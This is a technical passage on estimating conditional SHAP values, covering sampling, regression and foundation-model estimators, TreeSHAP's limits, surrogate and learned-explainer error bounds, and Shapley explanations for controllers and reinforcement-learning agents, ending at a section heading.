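Conditional SHAP values require a conditional average of the model's output for every coalition. These averages can rarely be computed directly from the data, because when features are continuous, often no other row matches the explained input on even one of them. Software can estimate the averages by sampling realistic values for the absent features, or by training a regression model to predict the averages. Other methods keep KernelSHAP's marginal draws but exclude, repair or down-weight the unrealistic inputs these draws create.

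### Sampling the absent features

Sampling methods change only where the filled-in values come from. For each coalition, the software draws $K$ sets of values for the absent features from an estimate $\hat p$ of their distribution given the present ones. It joins each set to the explained input's present values and averages the model's outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S,\, \tilde x^k_{\bar S}), \qquad \tilde x^k_{\bar S} \sim \hat p(\,\cdot \mid x_S).$$

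The regression with the Shapley kernel then proceeds as before. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tests many ways of obtaining $\hat p$, including three that Aas, Jullum and Løland described in 2021.

The nearest-neighbour method weights each training row by how close it is to the explained input on the present features. It keeps the rows with the largest weights, for instance enough to make up 95% of the total weight, and takes values for the absent features from them. If only age is present and the applicant is 22, debts and income come mostly from applicants in their early twenties. With many present features, few rows are close on all of them. A looser definition of "close" brings in more rows but weakens the link between the features. If every row counts as close, the result is the marginal value function.

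The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, fixing the first at $x_1$ gives the second a normal distribution with mean $\rho x_1$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The analyst only needs to estimate means, variances and correlations, which takes relatively little data.

Real features are often skewed, so Aas and co-authors also proposed a Gaussian copula. This method converts each feature to a normal scale using the ranks of its values, samples on that scale as the Gaussian method does, and converts the results back. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the method still assumes that the dependence between features has the Gaussian form.

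The Gaussian and copula methods can fail when correlation doesn't capture how features depend on each other, as in the earlier example of two features on a circle. If the rows lie evenly around the circle, the features have zero correlation, although each determines the other up to its sign. Both methods therefore treat the features as independent and produce inputs off the circle, just as KernelSHAP does. For an input whose first value is 0.6, the nearest-neighbour method would find rows with similar first values, and their second values would be near 0.8 or −0.8, as the circle requires.

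Generative models learn the conditional distributions without assuming a formula for them, and can handle categorical features such as occupation. One method fits a decision tree for each coalition to predict the absent features from the present ones, then samples training rows from the leaf that contains the explained input. Another trains a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to predict a distribution of values for randomly hidden features. A single autoencoder covers every coalition, whereas the tree method needs $2^n - 2$ trees for $n$ features.

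All these methods still run the model many times. With eight features and 250 samples per coalition, each explanation requires running the model on up to 63,500 rows. But the samples don't depend on the model, so a team that explains several models of the same data can reuse them.

### Predicting the output directly

An alternative is to train a regression model that sees only the present features and predicts the original model's output. If the training minimises squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional average. To see why, suppose the prediction for a particular $x_S$ is some number $c$. Writing $f(X) - c$ as $(f(X) - v(S)) + (v(S) - c)$ and squaring gives

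$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(v(S)-c\bigr)^2,$$

where $v(S)$ is the conditional value function. The cross term disappears because $f(X) - v(S)$ averages zero among inputs with these present values. The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the error is smallest when $c = v(S)$. Minimising absolute error would give the conditional median instead, and the results would no longer be conditional Shapley values.

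For the two sensors, a regression that takes only the second reading as input learns to predict 0 when that reading is 0 and 1 when it is 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$ at (1, 1). The regression learns from the model's outputs on ordinary training rows, with one query per row, so the model never runs on (1, 0) or (0, 1).

The simplest version trains a separate regression for each coalition. Another option is to train one model for all coalitions, usually a neural network, on rows with some features hidden. Frye and colleagues replaced the hidden values with a number that never occurs in the data. Olsen and colleagues set them to zero and added an input for each feature indicating whether it was hidden, so the network could distinguish a hidden value from a real zero. Their network had lower errors on all the real data they tested, though they also changed the sampling of coalitions and other details.

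Taufiq and colleagues argue that a network that must handle hidden features is harder to train than the model it helps to explain. The training set also grows quickly with the number of features if every row appears with every coalition. With 1,000 rows, eight features produce 254,000 examples and sixteen produce about 65.5 million.

Once the regressions are trained, explanations take very little time. In one of Olsen and colleagues' tests, where the model was slow to run, the Gaussian method took almost nine seconds of processor time per explanation. Separate regressions took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 test predictions in half a second.

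### Which estimator is most accurate?

Olsen and colleagues first simulated data with eight normally distributed features so that they could compute the true conditional values. The Gaussian and copula methods, whose assumptions matched the data, were the most accurate in most settings. Marginal sampling did well when the features were independent but was often the worst choice when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. The Gaussian method did worse when the simulated data followed a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. In that case, a method that assumed the correct distribution was the most accurate, and the autoencoder was generally second.

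The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues used a score based on the identity above. They averaged the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $\hat v(S)$ over all coalitions and test rows. This average is the squared error of $\hat v$ plus a variance that no method can reduce. The difference between two methods' scores therefore estimates the difference in their squared errors, but a single score doesn't show how close a method is to the truth. The score also assesses the value function rather than the attributions, in which errors from different coalitions may cancel. Still, methods with lower scores tended to have more accurate attributions in the simulations.

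The table includes a recent kind of estimator, the tabular foundation model. The best-known example, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a training table and new rows, it returns predictions for the new rows without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) used TabPFN as the regression for each coalition, on the same data and train–test splits as the earlier study.

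Lower scores are better, and bold marks the best in each column. The outputs have different units, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
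| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | **0.071** | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | **0.026** |
| One network with hidden features | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN predictions | **1.136** | **0.125** | 0.129 | 0.029 |

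The abalone model predicts age from seven measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, so ignoring the dependence made its attributions much worse. Among the older methods, a regression of the same type as the explained model was first or tied for first on every data set. The explained models were a projection pursuit regression for abalone, which adds up smooth curves of weighted feature combinations, a linear model for diabetes, a random forest for wine and a set of boosted trees for income. Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend matching the regression to the model.

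TabPFN had the best score on abalone and diabetes, where the models being explained are smooth, though its lead on diabetes was only 0.001. On wine, the version in the table, which its developers trained on real as well as artificial data, closed only about a fifth of the gap between marginal draws and random forests. This doesn't fit Olsen and Christensen's statement that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it doesn't win. Versions trained only on artificial data scored between 0.142 and 0.145 on wine, almost the same as marginal draws. On the income data, TabPFN came much closer to the best method. It took about three days on a graphics processor and the boosted trees took 35 days of processor time, but these times aren't directly comparable because the hardware was different.

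TabPFN's results also depend on how an analyst uses it. Because it can handle missing values, one shortcut is to give it the full training table once and mark the absent features as missing in the explained input. On the diabetes data, the version in the table scored 0.445 with this shortcut, far worse than ignoring the dependence between features. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the artificial tables TabPFN was trained on rarely had entire columns missing.

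### Why path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't give conditional values

TreeSHAP is a fast SHAP algorithm for decision trees and tree ensembles. Its path-dependent version needs no background data, so it can seem like an easy way to get conditional values. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch that matches the explained input. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

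Those shares depend on earlier splits on the path, but not on present features that the path hasn't used. For the plain sensor model $x_1$, the tree splits only once, on the first sensor. When only the second sensor is present, TreeSHAP follows both branches with equal weight and returns 0.5, whereas the conditional value is 1. TreeSHAP's attributions at (1, 1) are therefore 0.5 and 0, rather than the 0.25 and 0.25 that conditional values give.

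The results can also depend on the order of the splits. The two-sensor model, which adds 10 when only the first sensor reads 1, can be written as either of two trees with identical outputs.

| First split | $v$ with only $x_1$ present | $v$ with only $x_2$ present | Attributions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| On $x_2$ | 6 | 1 | 2.75 and −2.25 |

TreeSHAP doesn't avoid impossible inputs, since it reaches the branch for (1, 0) in the second tree. The attributions equal the causal values from the previous section for a system in which the sensor at the first split sets the other one, although the tree contains no causal information. A tree learned from data would have no branch for a disagreement that never happened. But if the sensors disagreed 1% of the time, the attributions would be almost the same, at 0.525 and −0.075 for one tree and 2.73 and −2.28 for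 the other.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026), recent TreeSHAP releases use the marginal version by default, which requires background data.

### Restricting the queries

#### ManifoldShap

ManifoldShap is Taufiq and colleagues' name for the compromise described earlier, which discards spliced inputs outside a chosen region. With $z^k = (x_S, b^k_{\bar S})$ for the input spliced from background row $k$, and a classifier $\hat g$ that outputs 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the value function is

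$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_k \hat g(z^k)\, f(z^k)}{\sum_k \hat g(z^k)}.$$

The analyst can train the classifier to distinguish real rows from rows with randomly altered features. This doesn't require modeling the conditional distributions, but the results depend on the classifier and the size of the region.

A narrow region can exclude most of the background. Suppose the background rows are spread evenly around the circle and the coalition fixes the first feature at 0.6. If the region spans distances from 0.95 to 1.05 from the centre, about 13% of the spliced inputs fall inside it. If it spans only 0.99 to 1.01, fewer than 3% do, so a background of 100 rows leaves two or three outputs to average. If none remain, the value function is undefined.

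ManifoldShap also doesn't correct the excess weight that marginal draws give to inputs that are possible but rare.

#### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows that resemble the explained input:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_k d_k\, f(x_S,\, b^k_{\bar S})}{\sum_k d_k}, \qquad d_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\bar S} - b^k_{\bar S}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

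This method measures similarity on the absent features, unlike the nearest-neighbour method above. The filled-in values therefore stay close to the explained input's own values, and if the data have no large gaps, the spliced inputs stay close to real ones. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how close the filled-in values stay. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary KernelSHAP. As the bandwidth shrinks, the attributions approach zero because the software compares the explained input with near copies of itself.

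Neighbourhood SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output among similar inputs, whereas KernelSHAP uses the average over the whole background dataset. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that outputs $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed, KernelSHAP gives $x_1$ the same attribution everywhere on the same side of zero. Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a larger attribution near zero, where a small change in $x_1$ would reverse the sign of the output.

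Trying several bandwidths requires no extra model queries, because only the weights change. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths. Estimates with small bandwidths are noisy where background rows are sparse.

The method has limits in the sensor example, where no data lie between the two operating states. Suppose the bandwidth halves a row's weight for each sensor that differs from the explained input. When only $x_1$ is present, the weight on (1, 0) falls from a half to a third, which reduces the influence of the hidden branch but doesn't remove it. For the plain model $x_1$, the attributions at (1, 1) are 0.27 for the first sensor and −0.07 for the unused second sensor. The unused sensor gets a negative attribution because keeping it changes which background rows count as similar. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues say that the method keeps the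 properties of marginal values when the bandwidth is small enough, but it doesn't keep them at a moderate bandwidth like this one.

#### RelShap

Lee and colleagues use exact rules between columns. Their software, RelShap, uses the database's declared keys, the query that built the table, and the data to look for columns determined by one or two others. In their loan example, KernelSHAP would combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap instead changes the life stage to "middle" and takes the remaining features from the background row.

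Such rules also save computation. If age determines life stage, the coalition with age alone and the coalition with both features have the same value, so the software needs to calculate it only once. For three features with one rule of this kind, the number of coalitions to evaluate falls from eight to six.

Lee and colleagues compared four methods on the loan model described earlier, whose output depended on life stage only for impossible combinations. Coalitions broke a rule 31.8% of the time with KernelSHAP, 5.1% with ManifoldShap, 4.8% with an estimated conditional distribution and never with RelShap. RelShap consistently ranked age first, while the others ranked life stage first for some applicants. But the comparison favoured RelShap by design, because the model used life stage only when an input broke the rule that RelShap enforces. By default, RelShap still draws features marginally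 if they are correlated but not linked by an exact rule, such as income and debts. A rule inferred by mistake would also distort the explanations.

An optional mode traces each row back to its source records. In the example, only one applicant is 35, so her age identifies her, and the software also fills in her employment and transactions. The coalition containing only age then has the same value as the full coalition. If each of her values were unique, all her features would receive the same attribution, as happens with matching rows.

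### What happens where data are thin?

Every estimate of a conditional average has some error, and the Shapley formula passes that error on to the attributions. Suppose a regression for the two sensors estimates $v(\{2\})$ as 0.9 instead of 1. The attributions at (1, 1) become 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.25 and 0.25, but their sum is still correct.

Errors are largest where few rows resemble the explained input on the present features. For example, if a dataset has 10,000 rows and a row counts as close on a feature when it is among the nearest tenth, about 1,000 rows are close on any one feature. If the features are independent, about ten rows are close on all of three features and, on average, fewer than one is close on all of five. Dependence between features slows this decline, but an unusual input makes it worse, and people often want explanations for unusual cases.

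When there are too few similar rows, each method has a different problem. The nearest-neighbour method has to use rows that aren't close. The Gaussian method draws samples from its formula, so it may again give the model unrealistic inputs. A regression doesn't query the model on new inputs, but its own prediction is then an extrapolation, with the uncertainty the analyst was trying to avoid.

An estimator that models the dependence between features can do worse than one that ignores it. On the census income data, marginal draws scored 0.041, better than the separate linear regressions at 0.043 and the network with hidden features at 0.045. When Olsen and colleagues repeated their simulations with different amounts of training data, marginal draws became more competitive with 100 training rows and less so with 5,000 or more. A method's claim to produce conditional values is therefore not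 enough, but the analyst can check it by comparing the method's score on held-out rows with the score for marginal draws.

### Confidence intervals

Most software for conditional values returns one number per feature, without a confidence interval. Gnasso proposes intervals for a feature's importance over a whole data set, but these don't apply to attributions for a single prediction, such as the +0.25 for the bank applicant's income.

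The importance measure treats the features as players in a different game. A coalition's value is

$$V(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S; X))^2\bigr],$$

where $v(S; X)$ is the conditional value function for a random input $X$. A coalition scores higher if its features predict the model's output more accurately. The Shapley value of this game is zero for a feature that adds no information about the output to any coalition, and positive otherwise.

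To estimate the importance, Gnasso splits the data into three parts and, for the rows in each part, samples from a Gaussian copula fitted to the other two. Random error in $\hat v$ would make the squared difference too large on average. He corrects for this by splitting the conditional samples in half, computing the difference from $f(x)$ with each half, and multiplying the two differences. Because the halves have independent errors, the product is correct on average if the conditional distribution is right. Averaging over the rows gives the importance, and the spread between rows gives its standard error.

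Gnasso tested the intervals on simulated data with 500 rows. A 95% interval should contain the true importance in about 95% of repetitions. With independent features, the intervals did so in 91% to 96% of repetitions. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the figures for those features fell to 73% and 68%. When the data had a form of dependence that a Gaussian copula can't represent, the figures were 80% and 88%.

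The intervals are most reliable when the features are independent, which is also when conditional and marginal values are equal. Gnasso reports that at a correlation of 0.9 the intervals remain unreliable even with more data, because the standard error underestimates the variation between samples. An interval based on the wrong copula is also centred on the wrong value, and its width doesn't account for this error.

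For features with a correlation of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data. If the two sensors count as one feature, they are always present or absent together, so every spliced input is a real operating state. The group's attribution at (1, 1) is 0.5 for both the plain and two-sensor models, whether the draws are marginal or conditional. The operator gets a stable explanation but can't see how the credit is divided between the sensors.

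## What happens when a surrogate is explained instead of the model?

All the methods described so far explain the original model's outputs, even those that query it only on real rows. Analysts sometimes explain or consult a stand-in instead, and researchers call three different kinds of stand-in "surrogates".

| Stand-in | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate inside KernelSHAP | Which features are present | An estimate of $v(S)$ for one explained input |
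| Substitute model | Feature values | An imitation of the model's output |
| Learned explainer | Feature values | Attributions |

The additive surrogate doesn't distort the attributions, because its coefficients are the exact Shapley values even when it fits badly. In the two-sensor example, it was off by 2.5 for two of the four coalitions. But errors in a substitute model or a learned explainer can change the attributions.

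People accept this risk mainly for speed or because they can't run the original model. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who wants to know why a proprietary system refused them a loan. Other analysts want a model they can read, such as a short formula. For instance, *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (Porcari, Materassi and Formentin, 2025) approximates a controller with a linear system around one trajectory.

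### How far off can the attributions be?

Let $f$ be the original model, $g$ the substitute and $d = f - g$ the difference between their outputs. A marginal value function averages a model's outputs over spliced inputs, so $v_f(S) - v_g(S) = v_d(S)$ for every coalition. The Shapley formula is linear in the value function, which gives

$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(d).$$

The error in an attribution is therefore the Shapley value of the difference between the models. Suppose the two models differ by at most $e$ on every input that SHAP queries. Then $v_d(S)$ always lies between $-e$ and $e$, and adding a feature to a coalition can change it by at most $2e$. Since $\phi_i(d)$ is an average of such changes,

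$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2e.$$

The attribution error can reach this limit. Suppose the original model outputs its single feature, which is 0 or 1, and the substitute outputs 0.1 for 0 and 0.9 for 1, so $e$ is 0.1. With 0 as the background and 1 as the explained input, the attribution is 1 for the original and 0.8 for the substitute, a difference of $2e$. Substitutes that avoid extreme outputs tend to make this kind of error.

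The gap between two features' attributions is also off by at most $2e$. For features $i$ and $j$, the error in the gap is a weighted average of $v_d(S \cup \{i\}) - v_d(S \cup \{j\})$ over the coalitions that contain neither. In the bank example, debts received +0.30 and income +0.25. If these attributions came from a substitute, the bound would guarantee their order only if the substitute's predicted risk was within 0.025 of the original model's on every queried record.

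Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound for the whole list of attributions. They conclude that attributions should change little after accurate distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. For marginal values, the imitation must also be accurate on unrealistic inputs.

### A perfect imitation with the wrong attributions

Developers usually test a surrogate on held-out real data. SHAP then evaluates it on spliced inputs, where the test does not measure the size of $e$.

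In operation, the plain model $x_1$ gives the same outputs as the two-sensor model. At (1, 1), however, its attributions are 0.5 and 0, while those of the two-sensor model are 3 and −2.5. This is consistent with the bound because SHAP queries (1, 0), where the plain model outputs 1 and the two-sensor model outputs 11. The relevant $e$ is therefore 10, although a test on operating data would have measured it as zero.

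Here the substitute hides the original's extra branch, but a substitute can also add behavior that the original lacks. If the original is simple and the substitute is a neural network with erratic outputs on unrealistic inputs, the resulting large attributions come from the substitute alone.

Lin and colleagues tested two logistic regressions on data with four features, the first two identical. One model had coefficients of 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1, so the two models gave the same output on every real input. Their marginal attributions could differ widely, while their conditional attributions were almost the same. When the researchers weakened the correlation between the first two features, the models' outputs began to differ on real inputs too, and the advantage of conditional attributions shrank.

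Substitutes for real models will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a substitute's predicted risk is within 0.01 of the bank model's for every real applicant, but 45% of the spliced records for some coalition are unrealistic, about the share that Zhao and colleagues estimated for census data. Two probabilities can differ by up to 1, so the coalition's value could be off by up to 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 1, or about 0.46. Most substitutes will do much better than this worst case, but a test on real applicants can't confirm that a particular substitute does.

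### What does a fidelity score measure?

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines a common way of scoring imitation. He trains a neural network $f$, fits a linear model $g$ to the network's outputs and calculates

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}.$$

This is $R^2$ with the network's outputs in place of the true answers. A score of 1 means that $g$ matches those outputs exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant equal to their average.

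A high score still allows sizeable errors. On data about medical insurance costs, the linear model scored 0.92, so its typical error was $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 28%, of the standard deviation of the network's outputs. The $2e$ bound depends on the largest error, which may be much bigger.

Eshbaugh's main experiment used California Housing, a standard data set for predicting house prices. He trained the models only on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested them within that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. The last two columns show each model's root mean squared error in predicting the true prices.

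| Homes by income | Fidelity score | Network's error | Linear model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% (training range) | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell by more than half among the lowest incomes. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network being highly nonlinear there. How the score is calculated may also contribute, because it divides by the variance of the network's outputs. If those outputs vary less among low-income homes, imitation errors of the same size produce a lower score.

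Among the highest incomes, fidelity was the same as in the training range, but the linear model now predicted prices better than the network it imitated. A faithful explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes, so better predictions don't make the linear model a more faithful one. They do show that the fidelity score doesn't measure whether an explanation captures what drives house prices. Similarly, on the insurance data, the imitation scored 0.92 but predicted costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on those costs.

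Eshbaugh's results show that a surrogate's fidelity score from one part of the input space may not hold in another, which is a good reason not to assume it holds for spliced inputs. They don't show how wrong a surrogate's SHAP attributions would be, because he compared predictions rather than attributions and all his test homes were real.

### Learned explainers

A learned explainer skips the calculation of Shapley values for each new input. The best-known example is FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, built on KernelSHAP's regression. KernelSHAP solves for new coefficients each time, whereas FastSHAP trains one neural network to output the coefficients $\phi_i(x)$ for any explained input $x$. Training minimises

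$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $v_x$ is the value function for $x$, and the software draws coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel. The network never needs to see a correct set of Shapley values. If its attributions don't add up to the required total, the software can divide the shortfall equally among the features. Jethani and colleagues prove that this brings the attributions closer to the true ones.

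FastSHAP saves a lot of time when there are many outputs to explain. On three tabular data sets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Explaining 1,000 small photographs took FastSHAP about two seconds and KernelSHAP seven and a half hours. FastSHAP also took eleven and a half hours to train, so it saves time overall only after about 1,500 photographs.

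FastSHAP works with any value function. With marginal values, it queries the original model during training on inputs whose hidden features are filled in from background data, so it avoids the mismatch between a surrogate and the original model. By default, it uses conditional values estimated by a second network, which imitates the model with some features hidden. In the tabular tests, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with the Shapley values of this estimated value function, so the accuracy results don't account for any errors in the second network.

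With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible FastSHAP explainer gives exact Shapley values for inputs from the data distribution. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proves a similar result that covers only the states an agent's policy visits. Neither result applies to inputs outside the distribution it covers. If a faulty sensor produced a reading that never occurs in normal operation, KernelSHAP would still run the model on that reading, but a learned explainer would have to extrapolate.

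Learned explainers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) includes an example in which a language model classified a restaurant review as negative. The learned explainer wrongly highlighted "Better than" and missed "not amazing", which a slower, more accurate method picked out.

Their remedy is to identify doubtful explanations and use more computation on those. One way to find them is to train several explainers from different random starting points and measure how much their explanations of each input differ. This could miss some errors, because explainers trained on the same data could all make the same mistake. Another way is to train a model to predict the explainer's error. For the most doubtful inputs, the software runs the original model on a sample of coalitions and combines the result with the learned explanation. In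 the restaurant example, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) build the explainer into the predictive model, which produces a prediction and its Shapley values together. This suits someone choosing a new model. A bank that wanted to explain its existing model this way would have to train the new one to imitate it, and the Shapley values would again explain a surrogate.

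### Checking on spliced inputs

An analyst who can run the original model can measure the substitute's errors on the inputs that SHAP uses. Let $m(S)$ be the average absolute difference between the two models over the spliced inputs for coalition $S$. If the features arrive in random order and $S$ contains those that arrive before feature $i$, then

$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[m(S) + m(S \cup \{i\})\bigr].$$

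Unlike the $2e$ bound, this one uses average errors, which the analyst can estimate from a sample. The two-sensor model and its substitute $x_1$ differ only at (1, 0). The average difference is 5 when only the first sensor is present and zero for the other coalitions. The bound is therefore 2.5 for each sensor, which equals the actual error in the substitute's attributions.

If the errors are too large, the analyst can add spliced inputs to the substitute's training data or correct the attributions directly. The correction uses the identity from the start of this section, $\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(f - g)$. The analyst computes $\phi_i(g)$ from the substitute, which takes little time, and estimates $\phi_i(f - g)$ by running both models on a sample of coalitions. If the substitute's outputs are close to the model's, the difference is small and takes fewer samples to estimate precisely.

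Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, apply this idea to the value function. They fit decision trees to the values of sampled coalitions, calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly and add an estimate of the Shapley values of the trees' errors. To keep the result unbiased, they estimate this correction from coalitions that the trees weren't trained on. In tests on eight data sets, the method's error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's, although the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP with few samples.

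Without the correction, the result depends on how well the trees fit. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses similar trees to divide credit for an image generator among the people who supplied its training data. Its algorithm computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, but the result still includes the trees' errors over all possible coalitions.

### Staying on real data

An analyst who can't query the original model can't check how well a surrogate matches it on spliced inputs. Conditional values don't require this check because they depend only on outputs for real inputs. The $2e$ bound then holds with an $e$ that the analyst can assess on real data. A weaker guarantee requires only the average absolute difference between the models. Over all real explained inputs, a feature's average attribution error is at most twice that difference.

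Both guarantees assume exact conditional values. If the analyst estimates them by sampling from a poorly fitting distribution, the substitute may again receive unrealistic inputs. The regression methods in the previous section avoid this problem and make the substitute unnecessary. They require only real inputs and the original model's outputs on those inputs, which a log of past decisions may already contain.

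Fonseca and Stoyanovich's ExplainerPFN also works from a table of inputs and outputs. They trained it to predict attributions for new tables, using artificial data sets that each came with a small neural network and that network's Shapley values. It performed about as well as learned explainers that had seen two to ten correct explanations from the model in question. They say that existing explainers can't be applied without access to the model, but this overlooks the regression methods for conditional values.

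The ExplainerPFN paper acknowledges that data and outputs don't determine a model's Shapley values. ExplainerPFN is meant to estimate the average Shapley values over the models that could plausibly have produced the outputs. Someone who considered the sensor models $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally likely would report 0.25 for each sensor, which is not the marginal explanation of either model.

This limits ExplainerPFN's usefulness in auditing for discrimination, one of the uses Fonseca and Stoyanovich propose. Like conditional values, its attributions can't show whether a model uses the sex column when other columns carry the same information. To find out, the auditor would have to inspect the model or query it on records that differ only in the sex column.

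## Which background suits a controller or a reinforcement-learning agent?

A controller partly determines its own next input, whereas a bank's model has little influence on who applies for a loan tomorrow. If the controller opens a valve, the pressure it reads a minute later will be lower. Its operating distribution therefore depends on its decisions, and changes whenever someone retrains or adjusts the controller.

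The same is true of a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent receives a state (a list of feature values) and selects an action. Its policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $x$ (this $\pi$ is unrelated to the Shapley kernel). If the agent keeps following one policy, the share of time it spends in each state usually stabilizes. These stable shares form the policy's steady-state distribution, which is the operating distribution of an agent in long-term use.

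Suppose a tank that isn't full has a 10% chance of being full a minute later, and a full tank stays full unless the controller opens the drain. When the tank is full, the old controller opens the drain 10% of the time each minute, and its replacement does so 90% of the time. In the long run, the tank is full 50% of the time under the old controller and 10% under the new one.

An engineer asks why the new controller has a 0.9 probability of opening the drain when the tank is full. With the new controller's log as background, the base value is 0.09 and SHAP attributes +0.81 to the tank's level. With the old controller's log, the base value is 0.45 and SHAP attributes +0.45 to the level.

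Some researchers use a different distribution, which gives more weight to early states. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$d(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(x_t = x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps receive 63% of the weight. That may suit a short game, but for a controller that runs for months it would mostly describe the start-up.

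### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) introduces SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which has separate value functions for what an agent does, how much reward follows, and how much reward the agent predicts.

For behaviour, SVERL applies the conditional value function to the probability of an action:

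$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\pi(a \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\,],$$

where $X$ follows the steady-state distribution. For prediction, it replaces $\pi(a \mid X)$ with the agent's estimate of its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

The outcome value function is the actual expected return from the explained state $x$ when the agent has only partial information there. Whenever the agent is in $x$, it chooses actions with the probabilities that the behaviour value function gives for coalition $S$. In every other state it follows its normal policy.

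A small grid world from Beechey and Şimşek's tests shows how much the three can differ. It has two columns and four rows, with the cell in column 1, row 2 missing. The agent starts in row 1 of either column, loses 1 point per attempted move and gains 10 on reaching row 4. The best policy moves east from column 1, row 1, where the missing cell blocks the way north, and moves north everywhere else. An agent following this policy spends one seventh of its time in column 1, row 1 and two sevenths in each of the first three cells of column 2, and it never visits column 1, row 3.

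The table explains the starting cell in column 1, without discounting and with correct return estimates.

| Quantity explained | Neither feature present | Both present | Attribution to column | Attribution to row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of moving east | 0.14 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Outcome: return | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 7.71 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |

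Without either feature, the agent moves east only one time in seven, so it needs seven attempts on average to leave the cell and its return falls from 6 to 0. The column's attribution is +4 for the outcome, because knowing the column lets the agent move east immediately. The column's attribution is −1.19 for the prediction, because an agent in column 1 is further from the goal than usual. An operator who confused the two explanations would therefore get the sign of the column's attribution wrong.

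*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* cautions that these attributions measure statistical contributions, not causal mechanisms. As with other conditional values, a feature that the policy never uses can receive credit. This also applies to attributions for outcomes, because the outcome value function takes its action probabilities from the behaviour value function.

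### How does FastSVERL estimate these values?

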